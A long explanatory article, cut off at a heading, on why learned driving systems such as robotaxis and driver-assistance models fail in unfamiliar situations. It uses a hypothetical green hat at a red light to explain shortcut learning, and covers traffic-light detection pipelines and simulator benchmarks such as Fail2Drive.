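# Brittleness of learned driving systems in unexpected situations

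## How a car reads a traffic light, and where a green hat could mislead it

A learned driving system is software that learns to perceive, make decisions or both from training data, whereas older software followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. Robotaxis and many driver-assistance products now depend on learned systems. These systems can drive for long periods without trouble, then fail abruptly in a situation that differs from their training data, sometimes in a detail that a human driver would ignore. Engineers call this weakness brittleness. One cause is reliance on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in the training data but are not the reason the action is right.

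Suppose a car is waiting at a red light when a pedestrian in a bright green hat stops at the kerb beside the crossing. The signal stays red, but the car moves off because it responds to the hat as it would to a green light. This example is hypothetical, and there is no known documented case of a driving system mistaking a hat for a signal, but cars on public roads have detected traffic lights where there were none. Whether the error could happen depends on how the system processes the lamp's colour between the camera and the brakes, which differs considerably between designs.

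### From the lamp to the brakes

Only a camera can detect the state of a standard traffic light, as Fairfield and Urmson pointed out in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (2011). Sonar, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) cannot, so they can't correct a camera that misreads the colour. Lidar can still measure an object's position and height above the ground, which could help a car distinguish a green hat from a traffic light.

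In a modular system, separate parts handle perception, prediction, planning and control, each passing its output to the next. In *Classifying Traffic Signs and Traffic Lights with SignNet and LightNet DNNs*, Rodriguez Hervas describes how the chip maker NVIDIA built the perception part. One network, WaitNet, finds intersections, lights and signs in the image. Another, LightNet, classifies each light by shape (solid or arrow) and colour. The split lets engineers tune detection for precision (few false lamps) and recall (few missed ones) without affecting the colour classifier, and it lets WaitNet use a lamp's surroundings as evidence. A planning rule then keeps the car behind the line if the lamp for its lane is red. In such a chain, the hat does harm only if the detector mistakes it for a lamp, because a classifier that can choose only among signal shapes and colours would then label it green.

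Many developers add a map to make that first mistake less likely. The map stores each lamp's position in three dimensions and records which lanes it controls. In *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019), a detector proposes boxes in the camera image, each with a colour. The software works out where the car is, projects the mapped lamp into the image, and keeps only one box for the final decision. Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015) explained that a detector that searches the whole image has more places to find a false lamp. Their method searches only the part of the image where a lamp of the right size could be, allowing for errors in the map and in the car's estimated position.

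A rough calculation shows how much this excludes. From a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a lamp 5 metres up and 20 metres away appears about 10 degrees above the horizon. A hat 1.8 metres up and 12 metres away appears between 1 and 2 degrees above it. An error of one metre in the car's position along the road shifts the lamp's expected position by only half a degree, so the hat stays far outside the search area. If the signal is instead on a low pole beside the crossing, with its lamp 2.5 metres up and also 12 metres away, the lamp appears only about 3 degrees above the hat.

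An end-to-end model is a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path or controls. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines such systems as fully differentiable programs, which means that training can trace an error in the final plan back through every layer and adjust all the layers together. The definition doesn't require a variable for the traffic light. A clear example is openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai that learned from recordings of human driving. In the release notes for *openpilot 0.9.0* (2022), the company wrote that its models "are never explicitly told about traffic-lights or stop signs" and had nonetheless learned to obey them. The network compresses each frame into roughly 700 bits before it computes its driving outputs, and the information that makes the car stop at red is somewhere in those bits, unlabeled.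 The company warned users to expect frequent mistakes, and the feature was still an experimental option when Schäfer, comma.ai's head of autonomy, wrote *Autonomy* (2024).

Engineers can add a label for the light to a driving system that was built without one. In *Real-Time End-to-End Stop Sign and Traffic Light Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added the state of the light to openpilot's existing outputs, because a planned path alone is hard to interpret. They left the driving functions unchanged, so the new output could show "red" while the planned path crosses the stop line.

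The two designs have also become more alike. The robotaxi company Waymo once used single-purpose modules, including one that detected when a light turned green, but according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), that approach became unmaintainable at scale. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the replacement, a large model that is trained end to end but still outputs explicit objects, their attributes and elements of the road map. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, cites Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who regards "end-to-end" as a training strategy that can be used with one component or several. For the green hat, the name of the design matters less than whether the system represents the lamp's colour in a form that a rule or a check can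 use.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can produce text about the scene, such as "the light is green", as well as a planned path. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded a case similar to the green hat. NVIDIA's driving VLA, Alpamayo 1.5, was approaching a junction where the light for traffic going straight on was green and the arrow for its own left turn was yellow. The model wrote that the car should accelerate because the straight light was green, and its planned path continued through the turn. The green light was real but didn't apply to the car's lane. When the researchers replaced the model's text with a sentence about the yellow arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop. Its average distance from the path in the recording, for the best of six samples, fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02.

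Other tests of the same model suggest that the text mostly does not control the car, although that result suggests it does. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, left the images unchanged and rewrote the decision in the text, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right". The most effective rewrite shifted Alpamayo 1.5's path about 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. In the 155 scenes where the model's unedited text announced a move to the left or right, the path ended on the announced side 71 times, which is no better than chance. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link. Inserting instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate into the same scene produced nearly identical paths, as long as the model had either the images or the record of the car's own motion.

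These findings are hard to reconcile. Karnik and colleagues had more than one example. In 300 difficult simulated clips, correcting the text during driving cut collisions from 15.3% to 10.7%. Their corrections described the scene truthfully, while many of the other studies' edits contradicted it. Text may therefore change the path when it agrees with the images and have little effect when it contradicts them, but this is only a guess. For now, a sentence about the light is weak evidence of why a VLA moved.

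### Three errors that look the same from the kerb

A bystander would see only a car leaving on red, but the error could have different causes, each needing a different safeguard. The software could have mistaken the hat for a green lamp. Green near the crossing could have made the car more likely to go, even if the software detected no lamp. Or the text the software generated could have mentioned a green light that was not there.

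**The system mistakes the hat for a lamp.** Mapped positions are the strongest protection here, for the geometric reason above. The true signal also helps because it is still red and in view, and a system that finds both a red lamp and a green one for the same lane can obey the red. So the error needs another condition, such as a lorry hiding the real lamp while the hat appears close to the expected place.

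A cautious rule for hidden lamps is to treat the light as red if the map predicts a lamp and the detector finds none. A car following this rule waits at every dead or obstructed signal unless a driver tells it to proceed. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a driver-assistance feature, is more cautious than the rule requires and slows for every light it detects, including green and unlit ones, until the driver confirms. A robotaxi has no driver who can step in this way. More importantly, the rule applies only when the detector finds no lamp, so it gives no protection if the detector mistakes a green hat for a green lamp where the map predicts one.

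Maps also go out of date, and *aUToLights* (2023) names road construction and maintenance as sources of error. Its detector can correct the map, estimating the position of an unmapped lamp from its apparent size and the known dimensions of real lamps. This ability is hard to do without, because crews put up temporary signals that no map contains. But if the detector can add lights that the map lacks, a green hat about the size of a lamp is again a candidate. The system also filters its readings over time, which would remove a momentary error, but a hat on a pedestrian who stands still for ten seconds would be harder to filter out.

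In this case, a green hat can make the model more likely to go without the model ever detecting a false traffic light. The colour, the crossing and the waiting car together resemble the moments in training when human drivers set off, so the model plans a longer path. A map of traffic light positions cannot reject a detection that never happened, and the missing-light rule has no variable to act on unless a second system supplies one.

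Some developers run a second system. NVIDIA pairs the stack that contains Alpamayo with a separate, safety-certified stack for perception and planning. Waymo checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, explained in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this is because even the best models "still hallucinate". Such a check would stop the car at the line if its own reading of the light were correct, but it is unclear from outside how independent that reading is. According to Waymo's 2025 account, one decoder generates both the paths and "signals for trajectory validation", so a misread colour could in principle affect both.

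A check for people in the planned path works whatever the light shows, so it would protect the pedestrian in the green hat if they stepped into the road. It would not stop the car in the scene described, because the pedestrian is standing at the kerb and the path is clear. The junction can still be unsafe to enter when the crossing is empty, because cross traffic may have a green light.

A vision-language model's text may mention a traffic light that is not there. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) lists references to absent objects among the main types of hallucination in driving scenes, along with failures to mention objects that are present. Karnik and colleagues show an example of the first type from Alpamayo 1.5, which generated a proposal to steer around a stopped vehicle when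 the stretch of lane was empty and had a stop sign ahead. A statement such as "the light is green" could be checked against the detector's reading at the position given by the lamp map.

Software can also monitor the text directly. Karnik and colleagues trained a second model to predict, word by word, whether a text would turn out wrong. It caught 86% of the texts that a language model had judged wrong and raised a false alarm on 10% of the correct ones. The language model found errors in 24% of the original texts, but the team had picked scenes in which repeated samples contradicted one another, so that figure does not describe ordinary driving. Using the monitor to correct the text increased computing time by about 81%, which is a problem for a car in traffic. The correction also helps only to the extent that the path depends on the text. If the same misreading of the image produces both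 the false sentence and the forward path, correcting the sentence may not change the path.

### Tests, and what counts as unfamiliar

Developers look for such errors in two kinds of test. An open-loop test compares the system's planned actions with a recording, without carrying them out. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it encounters next. Waymo compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. An open-loop test would register the wrong plan caused by the hat, even if it lasted a single frame. It could not show whether the car would have braked again half a metre later, once the hat had left the picture. A closed-loop test can show that if the simulated camera images are good enough for the hat to mislead the system.

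Either test needs somebody to think of the hat. Defining a system's operational design domain, the usual way of setting its limits, helps little with that. This domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the makers intend the system to drive. The training distribution is narrower. It consists of the situations in the data a model learned from and how often each occurs there. An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data, either in its elements or in how they are combined. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, stress that an input can be inside the design domain but outside what the model has learned. Their example is a sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, but a rare European sign is inside it, and the model may still have failed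 to learn that sign from a handful of images. Similarly, a dry city junction in daylight is well inside a robotaxi's domain, with or without the hat.

New elements are easier to prepare for than new combinations, because people can notice them in advance. When Waymo's engineers chose Austin as a test city, they saw that most traffic lights there were horizontal, whereas those at home in Mountain View were vertical, so they collected more pictures of traffic lights (Waymo, *Getting the green light in Austin*, 2016). A green hat at a crossing with a red light is a new combination of familiar things. Hats, green clothing, crossings and red lamps all occur in ordinary driving data, so a monitor that looks for strange objects would find none. There are also too many combinations for anyone to list, since a thousand familiar elements form about half a million pairs and 166 million triples, and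 "red lamp, crossing, green hat" is one of the triples.

In statistics, covariate shift is a change in how often different situations occur, while the right answer to each stays the same. In the notation that Hodge and colleagues use, p(x) is the probability of meeting the input x, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct label for it. A fashion for green hats would change p(x) but not p(y|x), so the correct label at a red light would still be "wait".

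## Why training can reward the wrong cue

Training gives a driving model no direct access to the correct answer. In behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from human drivers, engineers record camera frames together with what the driver did. They then adjust the network until its predicted actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible, on average. Training looks for the settings θ that minimise

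(1/N) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

where xᵢ is a frame, aᵢ is the driver's action in that frame, f is the network and N is the number of frames.

This sum does not include the driver's reason for acting. A driver sets off because the light has turned green, but at about the same moment the car in front pulls away and people start walking on the parallel crossing. The network can lower its average error by using any of these cues. A rule that fails in one frame out of 100,000 also adds almost nothing to the average error, even if the car enters a junction on red in that frame.

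A lamp classifier in a modular system learns the same way, but from images that a person has labelled "red" or "green". It has fewer misleading cues available if it is given only a small crop around the lamp.

### A green patch that helps in glare

Suppose that in an invented data set, "go" is the right answer in half the frames and "stop" in the other half. The network has two cues. One is its reading of the car's traffic light, which is right 90% of the time in clear view and 70% in glare. The other is a green patch at head height, which appears in 80% of "go" frames and 20% of "stop" frames, because in many countries the parallel pedestrian signal is green at the same time as the car's light. The two cues are independent within each kind of frame.

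Suppose the lamp reads red and a green patch is visible. In clear view, this happens in 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of "go" frames and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of "stop" frames, so the probability of "go" is 0.08/0.26, or 31%. In glare, the two figures are 0.24 and 0.14, so the probability rises to 0.24/0.38, or 63%. A car that acts on the more likely answer therefore waits in clear view but drives off in glare.

On the training data, no other rule based on these two cues does better. A network that follows the lamp reading alone is right in 70% of the glare frames, and one that also uses the patch is right in 80%. In clear view the patch never outweighs the reading, so accuracy is 90% either way. The shortcut pays only in the hard frames. If one frame in twenty has glare, overall accuracy rises from 89% to 89.5%, which would look to the engineers like a small, ordinary improvement. (Many training methods score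 the predicted probability instead of the final decision. By that measure the patch also helps in clear view, though less: about 0.10 bits per frame, compared with 0.24 in glare.)

Then a pedestrian in a green hat stops at the kerb. People don't choose hats according to the traffic lights, so the hat carries no information, and the true probability of "go" in glare with a red reading is 30%, but the network computes 63%. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if, as in this example, it adds information about the answer during training beyond what the core feature provides, but adds none in deployment.

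One remedy is to collect more "stop" frames that contain green patches. The table shows the probability of "go", given a red reading and a green patch, as such frames become more common. The patch remains present in 80% of "go" frames throughout.

| Share of "stop" frames with a green patch | Clear view | Glare | The car leaves on a red reading if the reading's reliability is below |
|---|---|---|---|
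| 20% | 4/13 (31%) | 12/19 (63%) | 80% |
| 40% | 2/11 (18%) | 6/13 (46%) | 67% |
| 80% | 1/10 (10%) | 3/10 (30%) | 50% |

With the probability of "go" at 40%, the car stays put in glare, but only by a small margin. If stronger glare cut the reliability of the lamp reading to 60%, that probability would rise back to 57%. The patch stops affecting the decision only when it is as common in "stop" frames as in "go" frames. Ten times as much data from the same streets would leave the first row unchanged, because it would only make the 80% and 20% estimates more precise.

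### Why ordinary tests miss shortcuts

Developers usually test the model on a random sample of recordings held back from training. In the invented example, this test would favour the wrong rule, because the rule that uses the patch scores 80% in glare and the rule that ignores it scores 70%.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, classified decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fit the training data but fail on new data from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on new data from the same source but fails on data that differ systematically. The intended rule works on both. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but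 its accuracy fell to chance on images where position no longer indicated shape, because it had learned the positions. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have worked on the images with the original layout.

They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then guess fairly well whether a patient had pneumonia from that hospital's usual rate.

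The article surveys such cases but doesn't prove when shortcuts will arise. Its definition also depends on human judgement, because someone has to decide which rule is intended and which unfamiliar data make a fair test. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified formal definition. A green hat is clearly the wrong cue, but other cues are harder to judge. A human driver dazzled by the sun, for example, might reasonably look at the pedestrian signal too. The invented network fails because its cue is too crude to tell that signal from a hat.

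### When the lamp is perfectly readable

A better camera would seem to solve the problem, since the patch raised accuracy only where glare had spoiled the lamp reading. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, showed that a model can rely on a spurious feature even if the true one is sufficient. They deliberately made the task easy, with five conditions:

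- The true feature determines the label completely.
- The true feature has the same distribution in training and testing.
- Among examples with the same label, the true and spurious features are independent.
- The spurious feature takes only two values in training.
- The two features reach the model separately, not mixed together.

Each condition rules out a simpler explanation for failure. Two causes remained.

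The first reason is geometric. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With enough training on separable data, it approaches the solution with the smallest weights that classify every example correctly with a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed in image data that separating more examples takes larger weights, though they didn't explain why. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the spurious feature for the many examples where it agrees with the label, and the true feature for the few exceptions. When driving, the network would rely on the green patch for most frames and fit the rest from their details.

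They also derived limits on how much weight the model gives the spurious feature. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify only the exceptions using the true feature, divided by the size needed to classify every example using it. If the spurious feature is coded as +1 or −1, its weight is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. Reversing the feature changes an example's margin by twice that weight. So if r is below 1/16, the weight is above one half, and reversing the feature makes the model misclassify an example whose margin was 1. As r approaches 1, the weight shrinks to zero.

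The second cause is statistical, and it appears even when the geometry of the data doesn't favor the spurious cue. At the start of training, all examples affect the weights about equally, so the first steps increase the weight on the cue in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. For the green patch, p is 0.8, so 2p − 1 is 0.6. With patches in 40% of "stop" frames, p is 0.7 and 2p − 1 falls to 0.4. Later steps undo this increase extremely slowly. The cue's influence relative to the true feature shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

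To isolate this effect in neural networks, the team started with a set of images in which the cue did not predict the label. They then copied the images where the cue agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The networks came to depend more on the cue, even though the copies contained nothing new. Training on a fleet's recordings of thousands of near-identical departures on green may have a similar effect.

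The proofs cover only linear models. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) extended the theory to a small non-linear network. In their task, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, while the shortcut is a single input. A traffic light has a similar structure, because the driver must combine the lamp's colour with whether it applies to the lane, and a green patch is a simpler cue than either. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If exceptions to the shortcut are vanishingly rare, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and zero on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. If exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule too, but keeps the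 shortcut.

Changing the training method may make models less likely to rely on the wrong cue. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature determined the label perfectly. Another, the shortcut, was ten times larger in scale and agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. The model classified every training example correctly, using the shortcut for most and random noise for the rest, so it classified under 40% of the test examples correctly. The team attributed this to standard training's tendency to maximize the margin, and designed losses that push all examples towards the same margin. They proved that a linear model with equal margins uses only the true feature when there are fewer features than examples.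 *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that a simpler change, taking larger training steps, also makes models more robust to misleading cues.

Puli and colleagues' proof assumes that a true feature determines the answer, but in glare the lamp no longer does. The best possible predictor on the training data then uses the patch, so a loss that finds this predictor more reliably would not remove the error.

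### Cues created by the car's own actions

A driving model's actions also affect what it sees next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem this can cause with two imagined networks that learn to brake from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes, while the other sees the road with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings well, but on the road the first network brakes only when the light is already on, because it has learned to treat an effect of braking as the cause.

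They called this causal misidentification, and found signs of it in results that Dequan Wang and colleagues had published in 2019 from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model that received the car's past path predicted held-out actions better than one without it, with an error score of 0.83 against 0.99. But when the two models drove, the one with the past path averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4 and needed more than twice as many interventions. Both collision figures varied widely between runs.

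As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could run with any subset of its inputs switched off, then searched for the subset that worked. To guide the search, they either asked an expert what to do in selected situations or let candidate versions act and scored the results. In two simple control tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes. The method assumes that the inputs separate into meaningful factors, and they tested it on control tasks and Atari games, not on roads. Letting candidates act in a real car would be dangerous because some would run red lights during the search.

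Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, disputed the causal explanation. In the experiments they examined, the learner could observe every relevant variable, so there was no hidden common cause. Plain behavioural cloning would find the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a model flexible enough to represent the expert's behaviour. They attributed the problem to feedback. A car that brakes by mistake receives "previous action: brake" as an input at the next step and keeps braking, which takes it into situations that the human driver never recorded. If the model errs with probability ε per step, the worst-case total error over T steps grows as εT², whereas a method that keeps querying the expert can hold it to εT. With one error per 1,000 steps and a drive of 100 steps, these values are 10 and 0.1.

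Spencer and colleagues accepted, however, that a hidden common cause would produce failures even with infinite data. The green patch and the driver's decision to go have a common cause in the junction's controller, which switches both the car's lamp and the pedestrian signal. When the lamp is clearly visible, it reveals the controller's state, and their optimistic conclusion largely applies. Glare partly hides that state, and the 63% then remains however much data the developers collect. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) similarly treats the road hazard in the dashboard example as the hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

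Feedback could still make the hat a more dangerous cue. If the car begins to roll, its own motion becomes a cue to continue, because in the recordings a car that has just set off usually keeps going. It is unknown whether any current system would behave this way at a red light.

Researchers have found fixes for particular cases but no general one. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes several fixes for driving. In one, ChauffeurNet's developers randomly hid the car's past motion while training the model. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) still call the problem a "standing hazard" in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* and point out that no fix for one instance has been shown to work on another.

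Guo and colleagues studied a small module that corrects a robot's main model by learning the difference between the main model's action and a human operator's. If the module also receives the main model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and must then learn the operator's whole behaviour from very few examples. They proved that this happens with any training set, so more data can't prevent it. They removed the input, and with two hours of human data their system raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%.

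This kind of fix works when engineers know which input is misleading and the driving system doesn't need it. They can hide a car's past motion or cover a dashboard, but they can't remove green from the camera image, because the car needs it to recognise a green light.

### More data or different data

The invented figures may overstate the problem in real recordings. Many "stop" frames contain green at head height from trees, buses, shop signs and jackets. If a green patch appeared in 70% of them, the probability of "go" in glare would be 33%, barely above the 30% from the lamp reading alone. The correlation also fails at scramble crossings, such as the one at Shibuya in Tokyo, where all cars face a red light while the pedestrian signals are green. A large fleet driving in many cities would record such scenes without anyone planning for them.

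Some evidence supports this optimism. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested networks on handwritten digits, with colour as a misleading cue. With 500 training examples, ordinary training scored 13 percentage points below a model that saw only grey images. With 2,000 examples, the gap was 3 points. More data of the same kind helped, presumably because a digit's shape is nearly always enough to identify it and the network only needed more examples to learn it. A lamp lost in glare is a different problem, because the information is missing from the image. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) found that methods for removing shortcuts helped little when the misleading correlation was moderate and more when it was strong.

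There is also a theoretical argument for varied training data. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. A car that coped with every combination of lamp, weather, clothing and street furniture would therefore have to represent what the lamp does and that the hat doesn't do it. But the theorem assumes an agent that already copes, and doesn't show that training on varied data will produce one. It also excludes tasks such as driving, in which the agent's actions change the environment in ways that affect the outcome.

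Geirhos and colleagues argued that making a data set several orders of magnitude larger does not remove its shortcuts, because large and varied collections still contain systematic biases. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over one million robot episodes from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, three of these models consistently went to pick up a Coke can. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different sub-datasets, and the models had matched the look of the scene to a task and ignored the instruction.

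Xing and colleagues calculated how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the camera angle, predicts a relevant one, such as the task, when two sub-datasets have nothing in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association is 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety within the two sub-datasets, measured in bits. With no variety, the association is 1, so the camera angle predicts the task perfectly. Twelve bits of variety reduce it to a quarter. When the sub-datasets overlap, the upper limit on the association falls further.

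They then tested the idea on a real robot arm. A model trained on one object filmed from one angle and a second object filmed from another tended to base its action on the camera angle. Adding a third object, filmed from both angles, cut their measure of shortcut behaviour from 0.6 to 0 and raised success on unfamiliar combinations from 20% to 75%. But in a simulated experiment, increasing the number of camera angles from two to ten reduced success to zero. The data were more varied, but each task had its own angle, so the angle still indicated the task.

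Driving data could have the same weakness. Recordings from ten more cities would help little if green patches coincided with "go" in all of them. Even adding Tokyo's scramble crossings, where a green patch doesn't always mean "go", might not be enough, because a network that can recognise Tokyo from its streets could ignore the patch there and keep using it elsewhere. The useful frames show red lights with irrelevant green objects in each city and lighting condition, especially glare.

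Research on driving data also supports careful selection, though it has measured overall performance and not reliance on particular cues. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the benefit of more data differed considerably for keeping a lane, changing lanes and turning, and recommended targeted collection. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues chose the mixture of driving scenes by how much each type improved test scores, and beat other selection methods with up to 80% less data. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones. Selecting data by test scores can still miss the green patch, however, if no test contains a misleading one.

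The theory doesn't show which shortcuts a real driving system has learned. To apply it to the green hat, someone would need to know how often green patches accompany each action in the company's recordings, how reliable the lamp reading is in every kind of light, and whether the network represents "green patch at head height" as a cue. Outsiders have none of this information, and even the developers can't list every cue in advance. Xing and colleagues had access to the robot data but still could not say which correlations the large models relied on. Experiments on a trained system can answer narrower questions. In simulators, they have exposed models that steer towards the next navigation point when they should be following the road. The equivalent experiment for the hat is to keep the lamp red, add something green at head height and see whether the car moves.

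## Experiments in driving simulators

In a simulator, researchers can test dangerous situations without hurting anyone, and they can repeat a scene with one thing changed to compare how the car behaves. Much of this work uses CARLA, an open-source simulator with virtual towns, traffic and weather. The tests are closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions, including its mistakes, affect what it encounters next.

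### Shortcuts that researchers found first

One of the earliest known shortcuts in CARLA, now called the inertia problem, kept stopped cars from moving again. Felipe Codevilla and colleagues described it in 2019. In recordings of good driving, a stopped car is usually not accelerating, because it is waiting for something. A model that receives its own speed as an input can therefore learn to stay stopped whenever its speed is zero. Such a model stops at a red light and then stays there when the light turns green.

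*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-stage model meant to prevent inertia, in which a stopped car fails to start moving again. The first stage decides only whether to stop or go, and learns from labels for traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles. The second stage uses that decision and the image to set steering, throttle and brake. In an empty town with familiar weather, inertia ended 17% of drives by a one-stage version and 1% of drives by the two-stage model.

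Many of the cars that still stood at green lights had a different fault. The team took the part of the image that most influenced the first stage, then searched the training images for patches that the network represented in nearly the same way. In 56% of the cases at a green light, the closest matches contained a red light. The model was attending to the correct lamp but representing it as red. This evidence is indirect, because the team did not alter the representation to see whether the car would then move. This error is the reverse of the one with the green hat, and it only delays the car. But the same model also made dangerous errors. Its rate of traffic-light violations was 14% in training conditions and 52% in a new town with new weather.

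Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found a shortcut that improved test scores. Leading CARLA models receive target points, which mark the route with map positions in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart. The researchers trained two versions of a model called TransFuser, one with target points and one with simple commands such as "turn right at the next intersection". The version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never left them, while the version with commands completed 56% and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre. When the researchers forced the car out of its lane, the planned path bent towards the nearest target point. The expert driver recorded in the training data always drives through these points, so a model can correct its steering errors by aiming at the next one.

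If the next point lies beyond a bend, however, the car cuts the corner. In tests at night, this took it into the oncoming lane even though TransFuser's own map of the road was quite accurate at that moment, so a network can contain the right information and still plan from the wrong cue. The researchers suspected that the cause was a step that averaged the network's features over the whole scene and so discarded their positions. When they replaced it with one that preserves positions, route completion rose to 93% and collisions with fixed objects fell by about half.

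They also found that models blend incompatible plans. The expert driver in their data chose one of four speeds between 0 and 29 km/h, but TransFuser planned speeds across the whole range because it averaged the options when it was uncertain. But blending can also prevent crashes. The team's improved model, TransFuser++, estimates a probability for each speed and drives at the weighted average. In an ablation, the model had 0.83 collisions with vehicles per kilometre using this method, compared with 1.25 when it drove at the most probable speed.

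Blending possible speeds could be harmful at a red light. In the invented data set with the green patch, the probability of "go" in clear view was 31%. A car that assigned a 31% probability to driving at 29 km/h and 69% to standing still, then drove at the average speed, would set off at 9 km/h instead of waiting, unless another rule prevented this.

### Fail2Drive: the same street with one change

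TransFuser++ largely fixed one shortcut, but later tests showed that it had others. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, argue that most CARLA results don't show whether a system has general skill or is relying on memory, because the tests reuse scenarios and objects from training. They built 100 pairs of test routes, averaging 219 metres in length, in a large virtual town. One route in each pair is an ordinary CARLA situation, and the other has the same location and traffic but includes a change from one of 17 new scenario classes. For example, a deer may cross the road where a pedestrian would have crossed. The rules forbid training on the new scenarios.

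The team tested seven learned models, including SimLingo and Orion, which are vision-language-action models (VLAs), and PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator and so needs no cameras. To check that the routes were drivable, the researchers also ran a program with hand-written rules and full access to the simulator's data. It succeeded on 97.0% of the ordinary routes and 95.3% of the changed ones.

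All seven learned models did worse on the changed routes. Their success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, and average success fell from 63% to 48%.

For most comparisons, the team combined the success rate (SR) with CARLA's Driving Score (DS), which starts from the percentage of the route completed and subtracts for infractions by multiplying in penalties. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

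HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

On ordinary routes, SimLingo had a Driving Score of 82.6 and a success rate of 79.3%, with a harmonic mean of 80.9. On changed routes, its Driving Score was 71.7 and its success rate was 55.0%, and the harmonic mean fell by 23.1% to 62.2. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, and it is zero if no run succeeds, even if the car drove most of the way.

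The table gives the average change in this score for the four models that did well on ordinary routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0.

| Change to the scene | Correct response | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| A situation that calls for new behaviour, such as a fully blocked road | Stop and wait, or follow slowly | −53.6% |
| An unfamiliar obstacle or layout in the lane | Steer around it | −33.6% |
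| An unfamiliar animal, vehicle or sign | Slow down or stop | −7.2% |
| An irrelevant object | Carry on | −4.4% |

The results for the other three models are less informative because their scores were already low on the original routes. UniAD's score for steering around obstacles rose by 84% on the changed routes, but only to 13.0.

### Missing cones, a painted road and an obstacle in plain view

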